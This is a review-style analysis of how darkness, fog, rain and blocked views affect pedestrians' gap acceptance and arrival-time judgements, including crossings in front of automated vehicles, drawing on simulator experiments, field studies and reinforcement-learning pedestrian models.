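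Pedestrians who crossed in front of a car that kept its speed set off at about the same point in the gap by day and at night. Lee and colleagues did not report how fast people walked or how much time they had to spare. If walking speed was also the same, night crossings had slightly larger margins on average, because people refused more gaps at night. But one participant said they walked faster at night because the driver could not see them well.

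### Waiting for a car to brake

Everyone eventually crossed in front of the cars that braked, because those cars stopped and waited. Some people stepped out early, before the car had lost a third of its speed, and darkness did not significantly change when they did so. Others waited until the car was clearly stopping, which took 6 or 7 s on average. This group took longer at night, but only when the car had no light band. The model's estimated delay, averaged over both speeds, both gaps and all participants, was roughly 0.3 s without the light band and practically zero with it.

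The simplest explanation is that braking is harder to see in the dark and that the light band gave people the same information. People who stepped out early did not need to see the car brake, so darkness should not have delayed them. By day, a pedestrian can see a car's body slow against its surroundings. Lee and colleagues suggest that people depend more on the headlights at night, though they caution that they can't tell from their data how much of the delay came from this. They also cite a video experiment by Ackermann and colleagues in which people noticed braking just as quickly in the evening as in the morning.

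There is little evidence that the display shortened the wait by reassuring people who felt uneasy in the dark. After crossing, participants rated how safe they had felt on a scale from 1 to 4. Among those who waited for the car to brake, the average was 3.51 by day and 3.29 at night, and older people's ratings fell more than younger people's. The display did not significantly raise the ratings. For cars that kept their speed, the paper's tables and discussion are inconsistent about which age group felt safer, so those ratings are of little use.

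The team also checked whether participants could see the light band from further away at night. In separate trials, people pressed a button as soon as they noticed the band, and their detection distance did not differ significantly between day and night. The band therefore probably helped more at night because people had less information from other sources, not because they saw it sooner.

That would make a faulty display more worrying in the dark. At the end of each block, the team showed the light band on a car that did not brake, and found no significant effect on whether people crossed. But each participant saw this only once by day and once at night, always with a 3 s gap that most people refused anyway. This is too little evidence to say whether people would trust a misleading display more at night.

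### Why participants thought night mattered

When asked afterwards, 28 of the 46 participants said the time of day had affected their crossing. Sixteen of them mentioned feeling less safe or more hesitant at night. Seven mentioned vision, including worries that the car could not see them. Six said the display or the lighting was clearer in the dark, and one of these felt more confident because the lights made the car more obvious. Of the 18 who said night made no difference, ten said they could see just as well, including one who said it "was not that dark".

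Both sides of the headlight argument appear in the answers, but unease was more common than the confidence that bright headlights might give. People may also have brought a habit of being careful at night into the simulator, which could explain why they crossed less often even though many could see the cars perfectly well. The answers are weaker evidence than the crossings because each person had just done one block by day and one by night, and could easily guess what the team was comparing. "More careful at night" is also the answer most people would expect to give.

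### Other experiments, with other results

In *A comparison of daytime and nighttime pedestrian road-crossing behavior*, Subramanian, O'Neal and colleagues (2022) had participants physically cross a single lane of continuous virtual traffic. They found no significant difference between day and night in the gaps people chose or in when they started to walk. Those who crossed in the dark had marginally more time to spare, which the team attributes to the combined effect of small differences in gap choice and timing. They conclude that pedestrians do not adjust to the greater risk at night.

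This does not necessarily contradict the Leeds result. Subramanian and colleagues assigned each person to either day or night, so differences between people could easily hide a small effect. In the CAVE data that Tian and colleagues used for their looming model, the critical gap varied between people with a standard deviation of about 1.2 s, judging by the model's coefficients. At that level, an experiment would need about 800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.17 s, and it would still need about 200 if the standard deviation were half as large. Testing the same people by day and at night, as in Leeds, removes most of this problem, but it also makes the comparison obvious to them.

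The two tasks also differed in what happened after someone refused a gap. In Leeds, the second car stopped in half of the trials, so a person who refused had a good chance of crossing safely a few seconds later. In continuous traffic, they had to wait for another gap. Unease about the dark may be enough to make people refuse a gap when they expect the car to stop, but not when they expect more traffic.

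In *Decoding pedestrian and automated vehicle interactions using immersive virtual reality*, Kalatian and Farooq (2020) reported the opposite result, that pedestrians waited less time before crossing at night. They recruited 180 people in and around Toronto and analysed 2,291 crossings by the adults. Participants wore headsets and stood at a marked crossing as AVs, human-driven cars or a mix of both approached. The vehicles braked if someone stepped out. The scenes also varied in weather, speed, traffic, road layout and lane width.

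The average wait in the raw data was 3.99 s by day and 4.08 s at night, a difference well within chance. Time of day was not a significant factor in the conventional statistical model either. The shorter waits at night come only from a neural network that estimated how likely a person was to start crossing at each moment. Kalatian and Farooq then used a method called SHAP to estimate how much of each prediction came from each input.

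The network estimated that night added an average of 0.38 on a logarithmic scale, making people about 46% more likely to set off at any given moment. If that were the true effect, and other conditions were similar, the average wait should have been about a third shorter at night, but it was slightly longer. The same doubt arises for walking to work, which the network linked with shorter waits even though, in the raw data, people who walk to work waited significantly longer than those who do not (4.44 s against 3.87 s). The network was also only modestly accurate. Given two crossings, it correctly predicted which would have the shorter wait 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

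Waiting time is also a poor substitute for gap size here. Kalatian and Farooq removed crossings with a safety margin under 1.5 s because they wanted to study safe crossings. If darkness had made people accept dangerously short gaps, they would have removed some of the evidence.

Lee and colleagues report that in a headset experiment on external displays by Bindschädel and colleagues (2021), people started crossing later, walked more slowly and felt less safe at night. This fits the general finding that pedestrians are more cautious in the dark, but not the Leeds finding that a display removed the delay. The benefit may depend on the display's design, since Bindschädel and colleagues tested four designs and Lee and colleagues tested only one.

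Starting later and walking more slowly reduce the safety margin when an AV keeps its speed, unless the pedestrian also chooses a longer gap. When the AV is stopping, they delay the pedestrian only slightly.

*Effects of External Environmental Factors on Pedestrian Crossing Behavior in Shared Spaces* (2025), a study from Eindhoven University of Technology, measured starting times, crossing times and safety margins as 60 people crossed in front of AVs in virtual shared spaces. Of the six factors tested, time of day is the only one for which the summary lists no significant effect. Traffic markings and traffic conditions affected behaviour and how people felt, while lane width, road surface and visual clutter affected crossing times and safety margins. Darkness may therefore matter less than street layout, although the study did not measure the critical gap.

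### How dark the virtual nights were

Lighting explains part of the disagreement. In Toronto, Kalatian and Farooq changed only the colour of the sky, to capture the "mental effect of night". People could see the road as clearly as by day, so it is not surprising that the average wait hardly changed. In Leeds, street lights and headlights kept the cars visible, but the scene was dark enough to make people uneasy. Neither experiment tested an unlit road, where people would lose the outline of the vehicle and most other clues to its distance.

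A proper test would vary street lights and headlights separately while keeping the gaps the same. *Improving the Pedestrian's Perceptions of Safety on Street Crossings* (Llinares, Higuera-Trujillo and colleagues, 2020) varied the colour of the lighting in virtual night scenes, but it studied how safe 60 people felt, not which gaps they accepted.

Another limitation of simulators is that headlights and other lamps look different on a screen than they do in reality, as Lee and colleagues point out. Real headlights can dazzle a pedestrian and hide the vehicle behind them, or make it stand out from much further away. Projected headlights may do neither, so these experiments are better evidence of how people feel at night than of how well they judge real headlights.

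## Rain, fog and blocked views

Darkness hides a vehicle's outline but leaves its headlights visible from far away. Fog and heavy rain make everything harder to see as distance increases, while a parked trailer hides one stretch of road and leaves the rest clear. Che and colleagues used this distinction to explain their results at the port.

### A poor view and a missing one

The share of an object's contrast that survives at distance D in fog is

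contrast remaining = e^(−k·D)

where k is the density of the fog. By convention, an object counts as invisible when about 5% of its contrast is left, which happens at a distance of 3/k. In fog with a density of 0.05 per metre, that is 60 m. A car at 50 km/h covers 60 m in 4.3 s, so a pedestrian who sees an empty road knows only that no unlit car will arrive in the next 4.3 s. Someone who wants a 5 s gap can't confirm by looking that they have one. But the fog is obvious, and it limits the view equally in both directions.

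Suppose a trailer is parked at the kerb on a clear day. A pedestrian stands 1 m past the end of the trailer, with their eyes half a metre behind its road-side edge, and vehicles pass 1.5 m beyond that edge. The pedestrian's line of sight past the trailer's corner reaches the near side of the vehicles' path only 4 m up the road. A vehicle at 30 km/h covers that distance in about 0.5 s, so the pedestrian gets almost no warning. Leaning forward half a metre lets them see the whole road, whereas no movement at the kerb helps in fog.

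People usually know when an obstacle beside them is blocking their view. Participants at the port rated the containers as dangerous, yet accepted the same gaps beside them. Parked vehicles had a clearer effect in Hong Kong, where people were less likely to accept a gap when the street had on-street parking (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Exploring pedestrian gap acceptance behaviour using immersive CAVE experiments*).

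However, besides blocking the view, parked cars might pull out, and people often have to step between them to reach the traffic. If participants at the port had learned the order of the gaps, they may also have worried less about what they couldn't see.

Several of the other Hong Kong results match those of earlier experiments. People were less willing to cross in front of heavy vehicles and more willing to cross where the speed limit was higher. They also became more willing to cross the longer they waited, unlike participants in the Leeds simulator. The study's summary lists no effect of rain or fog on the gaps people accepted.

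### Fog can make a car look faster

Many vision experiments have found that low-contrast objects seem to move more slowly. If that applied to cars in fog, pedestrians would think they had more time to cross than they do. But those experiments mostly lowered contrast evenly across the whole scene, as a dirty window would, whereas real fog makes a distant car much fainter than a near one.

*The effect of contrast on pedestrians' perception of vehicle speed* (Sudkamp and Souto, 2023) found that two kinds of haze had opposite effects on perceived speed. Participants watched pairs of three-second videos of a white car approaching a crossing, seen from the kerb, and said which car was faster. One car always drove at 50 km/h in clear conditions. The other drove at 20 to 80 km/h, either in clear conditions or in one of three kinds of haze. The first experiment took place online with 104 people, 80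 of whom were included in the analysis.

The last column of this table shows the speed at which the second car looked as fast as the clear one. A figure below 49.3 km/h, the speed for a clear view, means that the haze made the car look faster.

| View | Contrast left at 75 m | Contrast left at 33 m | Speed that looked like 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 100% | 100% | 49.3 km/h |
| Even haze | 10% | 10% | 53.5 km/h |
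| Lighter fog | 22% | 52% | 46.5 km/h |
| Denser fog | 2% | 19% | 48.0 km/h |

Uniform haze made the car look about 8% slower, and the lighter fog made it look about 6% faster. In denser fog, its apparent speed did not differ significantly from that in a clear view. In a second experiment, the lighter fog made the car look 8% to 10% faster, whether the road was bare, had trees along it or had regular markings. The researchers analyzed data from 31 students after excluding 25 of the 56 participants, mostly because they could not compare the speeds well enough, so the result describes people who were fairly good at the task.

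Caution seems unlikely to explain the higher speed estimates in fog, because people who rounded the speed up to be safe should have done so in the even haze too, but there they judged it to be lower. Sudkamp and Souto suggest instead that fog hides the early part of the approach, when the car's image moves slowly, so people rely on the later part, when it moves faster. Another possibility is that the car seems to accelerate because it becomes clearer as it approaches. The fog also made the white car darker, which can make things look faster.

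If people estimated the time left by dividing distance by speed, and judged the distance correctly, a 5 s gap would look like 4.6 to 4.7 s in the lighter fog, which would make them slightly more careful. In uniform haze, the same gap would look like 5.4 s. People with cataracts see something closer to uniform haze, so they may be at more risk of overestimating the gap on a clear day than other people are in fog.

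### Distance errors work the other way

Fog also makes things look farther away, which makes a gap look larger. *The foggy effect of egocentric distance in a nonverbal paradigm* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier fog-chamber experiments in which people overestimated distance by 20–30% by day and by as much as 55–60% at night. If a pedestrian overestimated distance by 25% and speed by 8%, a 5 s gap would look like about 5.8 s (5 × 1.25 ÷ 1.08).

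The earlier figures come from people who stated the distance in metres or feet, which most people do badly. Dong and colleagues used a task that needs no numbers. In their first experiment, 20 people in headsets looked at a ball 5 to 50 m away in virtual fog, then turned round and moved a second ball, in clear air, until it seemed equally far away. They placed it farther away when the fog was denser. But at a fog density of 0.02 per metre, the distances did not differ significantly from those set when the first ball was also in clear air.

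That is the same density as the lighter fog that made cars look faster. If misjudged distance caused the speed error, people should have misjudged distance at that density too. With only 20 participants, the experiment could have missed a small distance error. But Sudkamp and Souto also doubt that misjudged distance explains the speed error, because trees and road markings should have helped people judge distance and did not reduce the speed error.

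It is also uncertain whether pedestrians combine distance and speed in this way. They might instead rely on tau, the ratio of the size of a car's image to how quickly it grows. Fog changes neither, so they would judge the arrival time correctly as soon as they could see the car well enough. It is better to ask people directly when the car will arrive. Wessels did this in two virtual-reality experiments in *How do adverse weather conditions affect pedestrians‘ time-to-collision judgments?* Fog had no significant effect on the estimates in either experiment, though with 20 and 19 participants, the experiments could have missed a modest effect.

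How late the car came into view did matter. In the second experiment, Wessels also showed cars that appeared only when they were 41 m away or less, in clear weather. People thought they had more time with these cars than when they had watched more of the approach. At 50 km/h, a car covers 41 m in just under 3 s.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people misjudge speed in fog because they miss the early part of the approach. If missing it made the car look faster, and people used that speed to estimate when the car would arrive, they should have expected it sooner. Perhaps the speed error has another cause, or people judge arrival time without using speed.

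The late-appearance result may matter most for blocked views. A vehicle that emerges from behind a container also becomes visible late, so a pedestrian has less time than usual and may overestimate that time. The same can happen in dense fog, but there pedestrians have a reason to distrust their estimate.

Rain and snow add movement to the scene, which seems to have a different effect. Hecht, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating time-to-contact when vision is impaired*, showed 21 students a black sphere that approached and then vanished 1 to 1.5 s before it would have hit them. The students pressed a button to mark the moment of impact, on average 0.06 s too late without snow and 0.05 s too early with it, whichever way the wind blew the flakes.

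The snow in this experiment fell behind the sphere, so the shorter estimates cannot come from a worse view of it. The movement may have distracted people, or the snow may have made them more cautious. In a separate experiment with 24 people, a uniform haze lengthened the estimates by a little under a tenth of a second, which agrees with the slower speeds that Sudkamp and Souto found. Both effects are small and concern objects about a second away, when hardly any pedestrian would step out in front of a vehicle.

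Sudkamp and Souto cite an experiment by Feldstein and Peli in which pedestrians accepted smaller gaps in front of light-coloured vehicles than dark ones when the light vehicles stood out less from a bright background, so low contrast can lead to riskier choices in clear weather. The evidence on fog is mixed. Cars can look faster, which makes a gap seem smaller, but they can also look farther away or come into view late, which makes it seem larger. None of these experiments was about AVs, though a car looks the same whether or not someone is driving it.

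### Feeling at risk and choosing a gap

Even if pedestrians misjudge a car in fog, they may feel uneasy enough to want more time. *Influences of weather on pedestrian safety perception at mid-block crossing* (Zhu, Graham and colleagues, 2025) reports a Hong Kong CAVE experiment that tested this unease, but not its effect on the gaps people accept. The experiment varied the weather, gap size and vehicle speed at a virtual crossing away from any junction. People perceived more risk in rain and in fog than in clear weather, and rain raised perceived risk more at dusk than during the day.

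The team estimated these effects with inverse probability weighting, which gives extra weight to people who saw weather that was unlikely for someone with their characteristics. If most of those who saw rain were young, for example, the few older people who saw it would count for more. The weighting makes the groups comparable only on the characteristics the researchers measured.

Rain and dusk may each remove information that pedestrians could use to compensate for the other, which would explain why rain has a stronger effect at dusk. In daylight, pedestrians can still see a car's outline through rain, but at dusk the outline is already faint and wet roads reflect the headlights. Dusk may also make people more nervous in general, and risk ratings cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

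A higher rating does not mean a larger gap either. In fog, one person may accept the same 5 s gap as usual but give a higher rating because they feel worse about it, while another may become more cautious and wait for 6 s but give their usual rating. At the port, rain lengthened the accepted gap but hardly changed how dangerous a crossing seemed. The 2025 results from Zhu and colleagues therefore support the claim that bad weather worries people, but leave open whether that worry makes them wait for larger gaps. Neither Hong Kong study's abstract mentions AVs, so participants were presumably judging ordinary traffic.

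Experiments with AVs have rarely included bad weather. *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle–Pedestrian Interaction* (2024) found that only one of 31 studies varied the weather. That study compared a sunny day with a rainy, foggy night, and people felt less comfortable and tended to act more cautiously at night. Because the scenes differed in both light and weather, the comparison can't show how much of the caution was due to the rain and fog.

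Participants in the bad-weather scene also relied more on sound. This could help beside a container or in fog, where a pedestrian may hear a vehicle before seeing it. Sound is less useful in heavy rain, which is noisy, especially under a hood or an umbrella. Electric AVs also make little noise at low speed.

Snow similarly raised people's average stress level in *Ordered-logit pedestrian stress model for traffic flow with automated vehicles* (2022), a virtual-reality study of crossings away from junctions, with AVs in the traffic. The paper attributes the increase to poorer vision. Like the Hong Kong ratings, stress levels do not show which gap someone would accept. The larger Coventry study did ask people about crossing in front of an AV, and they were more willing to cross in sunny weather.

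### Rain also makes waiting worse

Rain makes traffic harder to see and lengthens the distance a vehicle needs to stop, so pedestrians have reason to want a larger gap. But getting wet also makes waiting at the kerb more unpleasant, which gives them a reason to cross sooner, as a mild deadline would.

Participants in a simulator stay dry, so virtual rain makes it harder for them to see but gives them no reason to hurry. The longer gaps in virtual rain at the port probably overstate how cautious people would be outdoors, at least if they had no shelter. This is less of a problem with fog, because standing in fog is seldom much less comfortable than standing in clear air.

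Observations of real streets include both effects. In *Analysing pedestrian–vehicle conflict behaviours at urban pedestrian crossings*, Ghadirzadeh, Mirbaha and Rassafi (2022) filmed pedestrians at three junctions with signals and two crossings between junctions in Qazvin, Iran, and modelled which gaps they accepted. In *Pedestrian behavior and safety on a two-stage crossing*, Li and Fernie (2010) filmed an eight-lane road in central Toronto from a rooftop, in fine and winter weather. In *Disparities in Pedestrian Crossing and Driver Yielding Behaviors*, Haddad, Podnar and colleagues recorded two junctions in Austin, Texas, day and night for several weeks. They also summarise earlier fieldwork by Bendak and colleagues in the United Arab Emirates and by Rafe and colleagues in Utah. None of these studies included AVs.

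| Place | Observations | Weather | What people did in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qazvin | 752 pedestrians | Rain | Took fewer risks |
| United Arab Emirates | 708 | Precipitation | Crossed against the signal less often |
| Utah | 5,589 | Precipitation | Crossed against the signal less often |
| Toronto | One crossing, filmed | Winter weather | Crossed less safely and against the signal more often |
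| Austin | 17,251 crossings, 104 of them in rain | Rain | No clear change |

Pedestrians seem to have acted mainly out of caution in the Emirati rain and out of impatience in the Toronto winter. One possible reason is the cold. Wind and slush make a long wait in Toronto miserable, while rain in the Emirates may even be pleasant. The Toronto crossing also had two stages, so people who obeyed the signals might have to wait again on an island in the middle of the road.

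The findings on temperature give some support to this explanation. In the Emirates, people crossed against the signal more often when it was hotter. Heat doesn't reduce visibility, so discomfort alone may be enough to make people impatient. In Utah, however, people crossed outside the marked area more often when it was hotter, but temperature had no significant effect on crossing against the signal.

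A better test would compare pedestrians waiting in the rain under an awning or bus shelter with those waiting in the open nearby, because the cover keeps people dry without improving their view of the traffic. If discomfort makes people accept smaller gaps, those under cover should wait for larger ones.

Obeying a signal is also different from choosing a gap, since a pedestrian may cross on red in a gap of 15 s or wait for green when the traffic leaves no usable gap. Of these studies, only the one in Qazvin modelled gap acceptance. Pedestrians there crossed with 1.44 s to spare on average, and rain mattered less than the speed of the approaching vehicle, whether the pedestrian ran and whether they had a child with them. Traffic often slows down in rain, which could make crossings look less risky even if pedestrians behaved as usual, but Ghadirzadeh and colleagues included vehicle speed in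 their model.

In field studies, apparent effects of weather on crossing behavior may also arise because different people go out in bad weather. In Austin, it rained during 2.1% of the recorded hours, but only 0.6% of the crossings took place in the rain. More than half of the rain fell at dawn or at night, when few people were out anyway, but some people presumably stayed indoors or drove. Those who still walked may have had appointments to keep or not minded getting wet.

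The Austin figures also show that a study of rain needs a lot of data. People broke the crossing rules in 9.6% of crossings in the rain and 8.1% in dry weather. With only 104 crossings in the rain, the true rate for rain could be anywhere from about 5% to 17%, so people could be more cautious in the rain or much less cautious. Haddad and colleagues left weather out of their models for this reason.

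Drivers in Austin may have behaved differently in the rain too. They failed to give way in 10 of 27 encounters (37%), compared with 13% in dry weather. Chance would rarely produce a difference this large if the encounters were independent, but the rainy ones came from a few hours at two junctions, and Haddad and colleagues draw no conclusion from the difference. If drivers do give way less often in the rain, pedestrians have good reason to be careful even when they can see well. That part of their caution would depend on how they expect drivers to behave, so it might not apply to an AV.

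## Whether larger gaps make up for poorer perception

At the port, people accepted gaps 7% to 13% longer in darkness, fog and rain, and in the Leeds simulator they rejected more gaps at night. The usual explanation is that people allow more time to compensate for perceiving the traffic less well. This keeps them as safe as they are in good visibility only if they notice that their judgement is worse, want to take no more risk than usual, and add enough time.

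A larger gap suggests at most that pedestrians noticed their poorer perception and cared about it, and it may not show even that. In the experiments by Sudkamp and Souto, light fog made a car look faster, so a pedestrian who noticed no problem might wait for a longer gap in fog because it looked no longer than usual. Gap size alone also can't show that the extra time was enough, because that depends on how much the pedestrian's judgement had worsened.

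### How much extra time is enough

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pedestrian's errors in judging arrival time follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 s on a clear day, and that the rest of the crossing goes as planned. They must plan for a margin of 1.96 standard deviations, or 0.98 s, to have a negative margin in only 2.5% of crossings. If fog doubles the standard deviation to 1 s, the planned margin must also double, so they need a gap about 1 s longer. Increasing a 5 s gap by 10% adds only 0.5 s, about half of what they need.

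| Extra time in fog | Planned margin | Chance of a negative margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 s | 16% |
| 0.5 s | 1.48 s | 7% |
| 0.98 s | 1.96 s | 2.5% |

The extra half second removes about two-thirds of the added risk, but a negative margin is still nearly three times as likely as on a clear day. If fog had raised the standard deviation only to 0.76 s, half a second would have compensated fully. To tell which is the case, researchers would have to measure how much the same people's arrival estimates vary in fog and in clear air. Wessels found that the average estimate did not change in fog, but this does not settle the question, because larger errors in both directions can cancel out.

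A larger gap also helps only if pedestrians still have the extra time when they finish crossing. In the port experiment, accepted gaps grew by roughly 0.6 s in rain, but the estimated safety margin did not grow. *Modeling Pedestrian Crossing Behavior* reanalyses data from the Leeds night experiment and finds that at night people set off 0.06 s earlier in front of cars that kept their speed, and walked at the same pace as by day. They therefore probably had slightly more time to spare at night, but nobody measured how much less accurately they judged the cars.

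### Knowing one's own limits

Older pedestrians have a similar problem, because they walk more slowly and so need longer gaps. Stafford and colleagues cite two studies in which people in their seventies chose longer gaps than younger adults. But Ye and colleagues cite an experiment in which older people pressed a key instead of walking. They made the same choices as younger people and did not realise that this left them smaller safety margins. So people do not reliably notice a decline in their abilities, at least when it is gradual and they don't have to walk.

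In *Time at the curb, not the rate of head scanning*, Erkat-Cohen, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) had ten sighted adults cross a virtual street with normal vision and with filters that cut their sharpness of vision to about a hundredth of normal. They took 1.57 times as long to step off the kerb with the filters as without. Another 17 adults, with severe or profound visual impairment, took 1.82 times as long as the sighted group did with normal vision.

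These people responded to poor vision by taking more time before they moved. The experiment could not show whether they would also have waited for larger gaps, because the moving vehicles gave way. Looking for longer helps if a pedestrian does it before the gap opens, but once it has opened, each extra second of looking leaves one second less for crossing. Erkat-Cohen and colleagues also cite evidence that people with severe loss of peripheral vision accept gaps that are too short more often than sighted people do, whereas people with low vision who travel independently judge gaps as accurately as sighted people. Experience may have taught some of these independent travelers what they can and cannot judge.

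Even people who know how unreliable their timing is may allow too little for it. Laboratory tasks with points at stake have produced conflicting results. In *Optimal Compensation for Temporal Uncertainty in Movement Planning* (Hudson, Maloney and Landy, 2008), five people, one of them an author, reached to touch a screen within a set time window. They earned 12 points for a hit and lost 36 for arriving too early in some conditions and too late in others. The researchers added random timing errors with a standard deviation of 25 milliseconds. Participants shifted their timing away from the penalty by almost exactly the amount that would earn the most points, so they had allowed for both their own variability and the added errors.

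Ota, Shinya and Kudo (2015), in *Motor planning under temporal uncertainty is suboptimal*, got a different result with a different pattern of rewards. Sixteen people tried to press a button just before a deadline 2.3 s after a signal. Later presses earned more points, but presses after the deadline earned nothing. Given how much their timing varied, they should have aimed for an average of 270 ms before the deadline, but they aimed for 154 ms. Twelve others did a mirror-image task, where pressing too soon earned nothing, and they also left too small a margin. People with more variable timing left clearly larger margins in the second task, but the link was not significant in the first. According to *Sub-optimality in motor planning is retained throughout 9 days practice*, the error persisted through 2,250 practice trials.

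Crossing a road is more like the task that Ota and colleagues used, because taking a shorter gap gets the pedestrian across sooner unless the gap is so short that they are hit. That is a reason to doubt that people add enough time. But participants in that task only risked losing points, and people may leave much more room when they could be hurt. Pedestrians also get less help from experience. Ota and colleagues told participants after every attempt how many milliseconds off they were, whereas a pedestrian who misjudges a car by a second usually reaches the far side without finding out.

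### A simulated pedestrian with imperfect sight

Another approach is to work out what someone with poor sight ought to do, then see whether people do it. Wang and colleagues did this in 2024 with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by repeated trial which actions earn the most reward. Their simulated pedestrian watches one approaching vehicle and decides at each moment whether to go.

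The model's pedestrian estimates the vehicle's distance from how far below the horizon it appears, and the model adds a random error to that angle. A small error in the angle shifts the apparent distance far more at long range. With an eye height of 1.6 m, an error of 0.1° shifts it by about 0.4 m at 20 m, 1.7 m at 40 m and 6.4 m at 80 m. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining unreliable measurements, then turns successive observations into a running estimate of the vehicle's position and speed.

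The program earns 20 points for crossing safely, and loses 20 if the vehicle hits it and 0.01 for each second that passes. The penalty for stepping out in front of a looming vehicle is a fixed weight divided by the estimated time to arrival, so it is twice as large for a vehicle 2 s away as for one 4 s away, whatever the vehicle's size.

Wang and colleagues compared versions of the model with the choices of 20 people in virtual reality. Each person saw a vehicle approach 14 times, at 25 or 50 km/h. The vehicle kept its speed in six approaches and stopped in eight.

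| Version | Akaike score (lower is better) | Average error in starting time |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect sight, no dislike of looming | 2,578 | 2.90 s |
| Dislike of looming only | 1,227 | 0.94 s |
| Imperfect sight only | 1,215 | 1.30 s |
| Both, fitted to each person | 1,146 | 0.34 s |
| Both, one setting for everyone | 1,098 | 0.36 s |

The model needed both the visual errors and the dislike of looming to fit the data. Without the visual errors, the simulated pedestrian accepted the same time gaps for fast and slow vehicles that did not brake. Removing the dislike of looming made it insensitive to how far away a braking vehicle stopped.

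The model is less useful for deciding whether people compensate, because it receives its own level of visual error, and the uncertainty of each estimate, as inputs. People may not have such accurate information about how badly they see. Among the versions of the model with imperfect sight, larger visual errors led to slightly earlier crossings on average, not more cautious ones. The version with perfect sight crossed at once whenever that was safe. Wang and colleagues suggest that waiting has little benefit when the model can't distinguish a safe moment from a dangerous one.

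The weight given to time may also have contributed. The time penalty is only 0.01 points per second, but the learning method also discounts later rewards by 1% per step. If a step is the 0.1 s at which the simulation runs, a safe crossing 5 s from now is worth only 12.1 points instead of 20. Leaving looming aside, a program with these settings should accept a collision risk of almost 20% to avoid a 5 s wait. A careful person would not take that risk, so such a program is a poor guide to how much time that person would add in fog.

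The claim that it is rational to accept shorter gaps before faster cars is open to a similar doubt. Wang and colleagues think their simulated pedestrian accepts shorter gaps before faster cars because its estimates of arrival time vary more for slow ones. But the same visual error causes a larger timing error for a fast car. For a car 4 s away, an error of 0.1° amounts to 0.12 s at 25 km/h and 0.23 s at 50 km/h. The extra variation for slow cars probably comes from the filter's starting assumptions, which allow the same error in speed for a slow car as for a fast one. If so, the result depends on a modelling choice as well as on human eyesight.

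### Adding legs, drivers and traffic

The model in *Modeling Pedestrian Crossing Behavior* also includes limits on walking. The simulated pedestrian picks a new speed at each step, can't change it mid-step, and incurs a penalty for the effort of speeding up. The team fitted the model to the Leeds day and night data with five settings per person: penalties for looming, time and effort, and separate visual errors for day and night. It reproduced 13 of the 19 significant effects in the data, including the lower willingness to cross at night. A version without the limits on walking reproduced four, and one without the limits on sight reproduced five. The full model also explains faster walking in short gaps as a balance between saving time and saving effort.

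The team expected larger visual errors to explain the caution at night, but found no clear correlation between the two. The caution would be good evidence for compensation if the people with the largest errors had also been the choosiest about gaps. Because the model had a separate night setting for each person, it could match the difference between day and night without explaining it.

*Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints* (Wang, Dogar and Markkula, 2025) trains a simulated pedestrian and driver together and compares them with 34 real encounters at a zebra crossing in Leeds. The pedestrian chooses where to look and sees less sharply away from the centre of its gaze. With limits on both sight and movement, the simulated paths were on average 2.9 m from the real ones, against 4.6 to 5.6 m for versions without one or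 both limits. The pedestrian learned to look towards the car only when fast movement was penalised, since otherwise it could dash across. Perception in this model is therefore partly a choice, and someone in fog could respond by looking harder instead of waiting for a larger gap.

The team set the time penalty by hand because trying to estimate it from the data made training slower and less stable. The model therefore provides little evidence about how deadlines affect pedestrians.

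The 2026 model by Wang and colleagues (a different team) crosses several lanes of moving traffic in a driving simulator. It gains 40 points for reaching the other side, and loses 120 for a collision, 3 for coming within 3 m of a vehicle and 0.2 for each second. After a long enough wait, it accepts gaps that it rejected at first. But the visual error, weather and light never change, so the model has not been trained or tested in fog. Although it may move like a person, vehicles hit it in 7.5% of 10,000 test crossings, which is far above a real pedestrian's risk.

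### Deadline, truck and fog together

None of these papers tests a deadline, a truck and fog in combination, but the reasoning behind the models can be reduced to a small calculation. Say that a negative margin costs the pedestrian H, and that holding out for each extra second of gap costs k, because long gaps take longer to come along. The best margin to plan for is the one that makes this sum smallest:

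H × (chance of a negative margin) + k × (planned margin)

If errors in judging arrival time follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the answer is

planned margin = s × √(2·ln(H/(k·s·√(2π))))

This example uses the clear-day pedestrian from before, with s at 0.5 s and a 2.5% chance of a negative margin, and assumes that this was their best choice. A deadline then doubles k, a truck doubles H and fog doubles s. The doublings are arbitrary, so the pattern is more informative than the exact figures.

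| | Planned margin, clear | Planned margin, fog | Added in fog | Negative margins, clear | Negative margins, fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.98 s | 1.57 s | 0.59 s | 2.5% | 5.9% |
| Car, deadline | 0.78 s | 1.03 s | 0.25 s | 5.9% | 15% |
| Truck | 1.14 s | 1.96 s | 0.82 s | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| Truck, deadline | 0.98 s | 1.57 s | 0.59 s | 2.5% | 5.9% |

In fog, a pedestrian who makes the best possible choice adds 0.59 s to the gap they accept, less than the 0.98 s needed to keep risk steady, because making the crossing safer now takes more waiting. A half-second increase like the one at the port could therefore be close to the best choice and still leave people in more danger. "Compensation" can mean either the best increase or the increase that keeps risk steady.

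In this calculation, the deadline cuts the extra gap that pedestrians require in fog by more than half. Che and colleagues claimed this effect, but their eight scenes could not test it. The effect arises because the deadline makes waiting worse for pedestrians, without urgency having to override risk. A truck instead makes them respond more strongly to fog.

Once the planned margin is smaller than the standard deviation of the errors, however, larger errors reduce the best margin instead of increasing it. The hurried pedestrian in fog is almost at that point. If denser fog raised s to 1.5 s, their best margin would drop to 0.76 s, slightly less than on a clear day. This may be why the impatient pedestrian in the first model crossed earlier when they saw less well.

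The published models would need changes before they could make all of these predictions. They include no information about vehicle size for the pedestrian to use and apply the same penalty to every collision, so a truck would differ from a car mainly in taking longer to get clear of. They also treat the effect of poor visibility as random error in the pedestrian's judgement, but fog can bias everyone's judgement in the same direction or hide a car until it is close. A pedestrian who knows only that their errors have grown would not correct for either effect.

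### Simple rules instead

People might choose the same larger gaps without any sense of how reliable their judgement is. They could follow a simple rule, such as waiting if the vehicle is too close or looming too fast, and wait a little longer when it is very large, hard to see or otherwise unsettling. Crosato, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, cite evidence that pedestrians rely more on distance than on time to arrival, but add that a more recent study found that people combine distance, speed and time. Stafford and colleagues report that older adults often use distance-based rules, which lead them to cross in front of fast vehicles.

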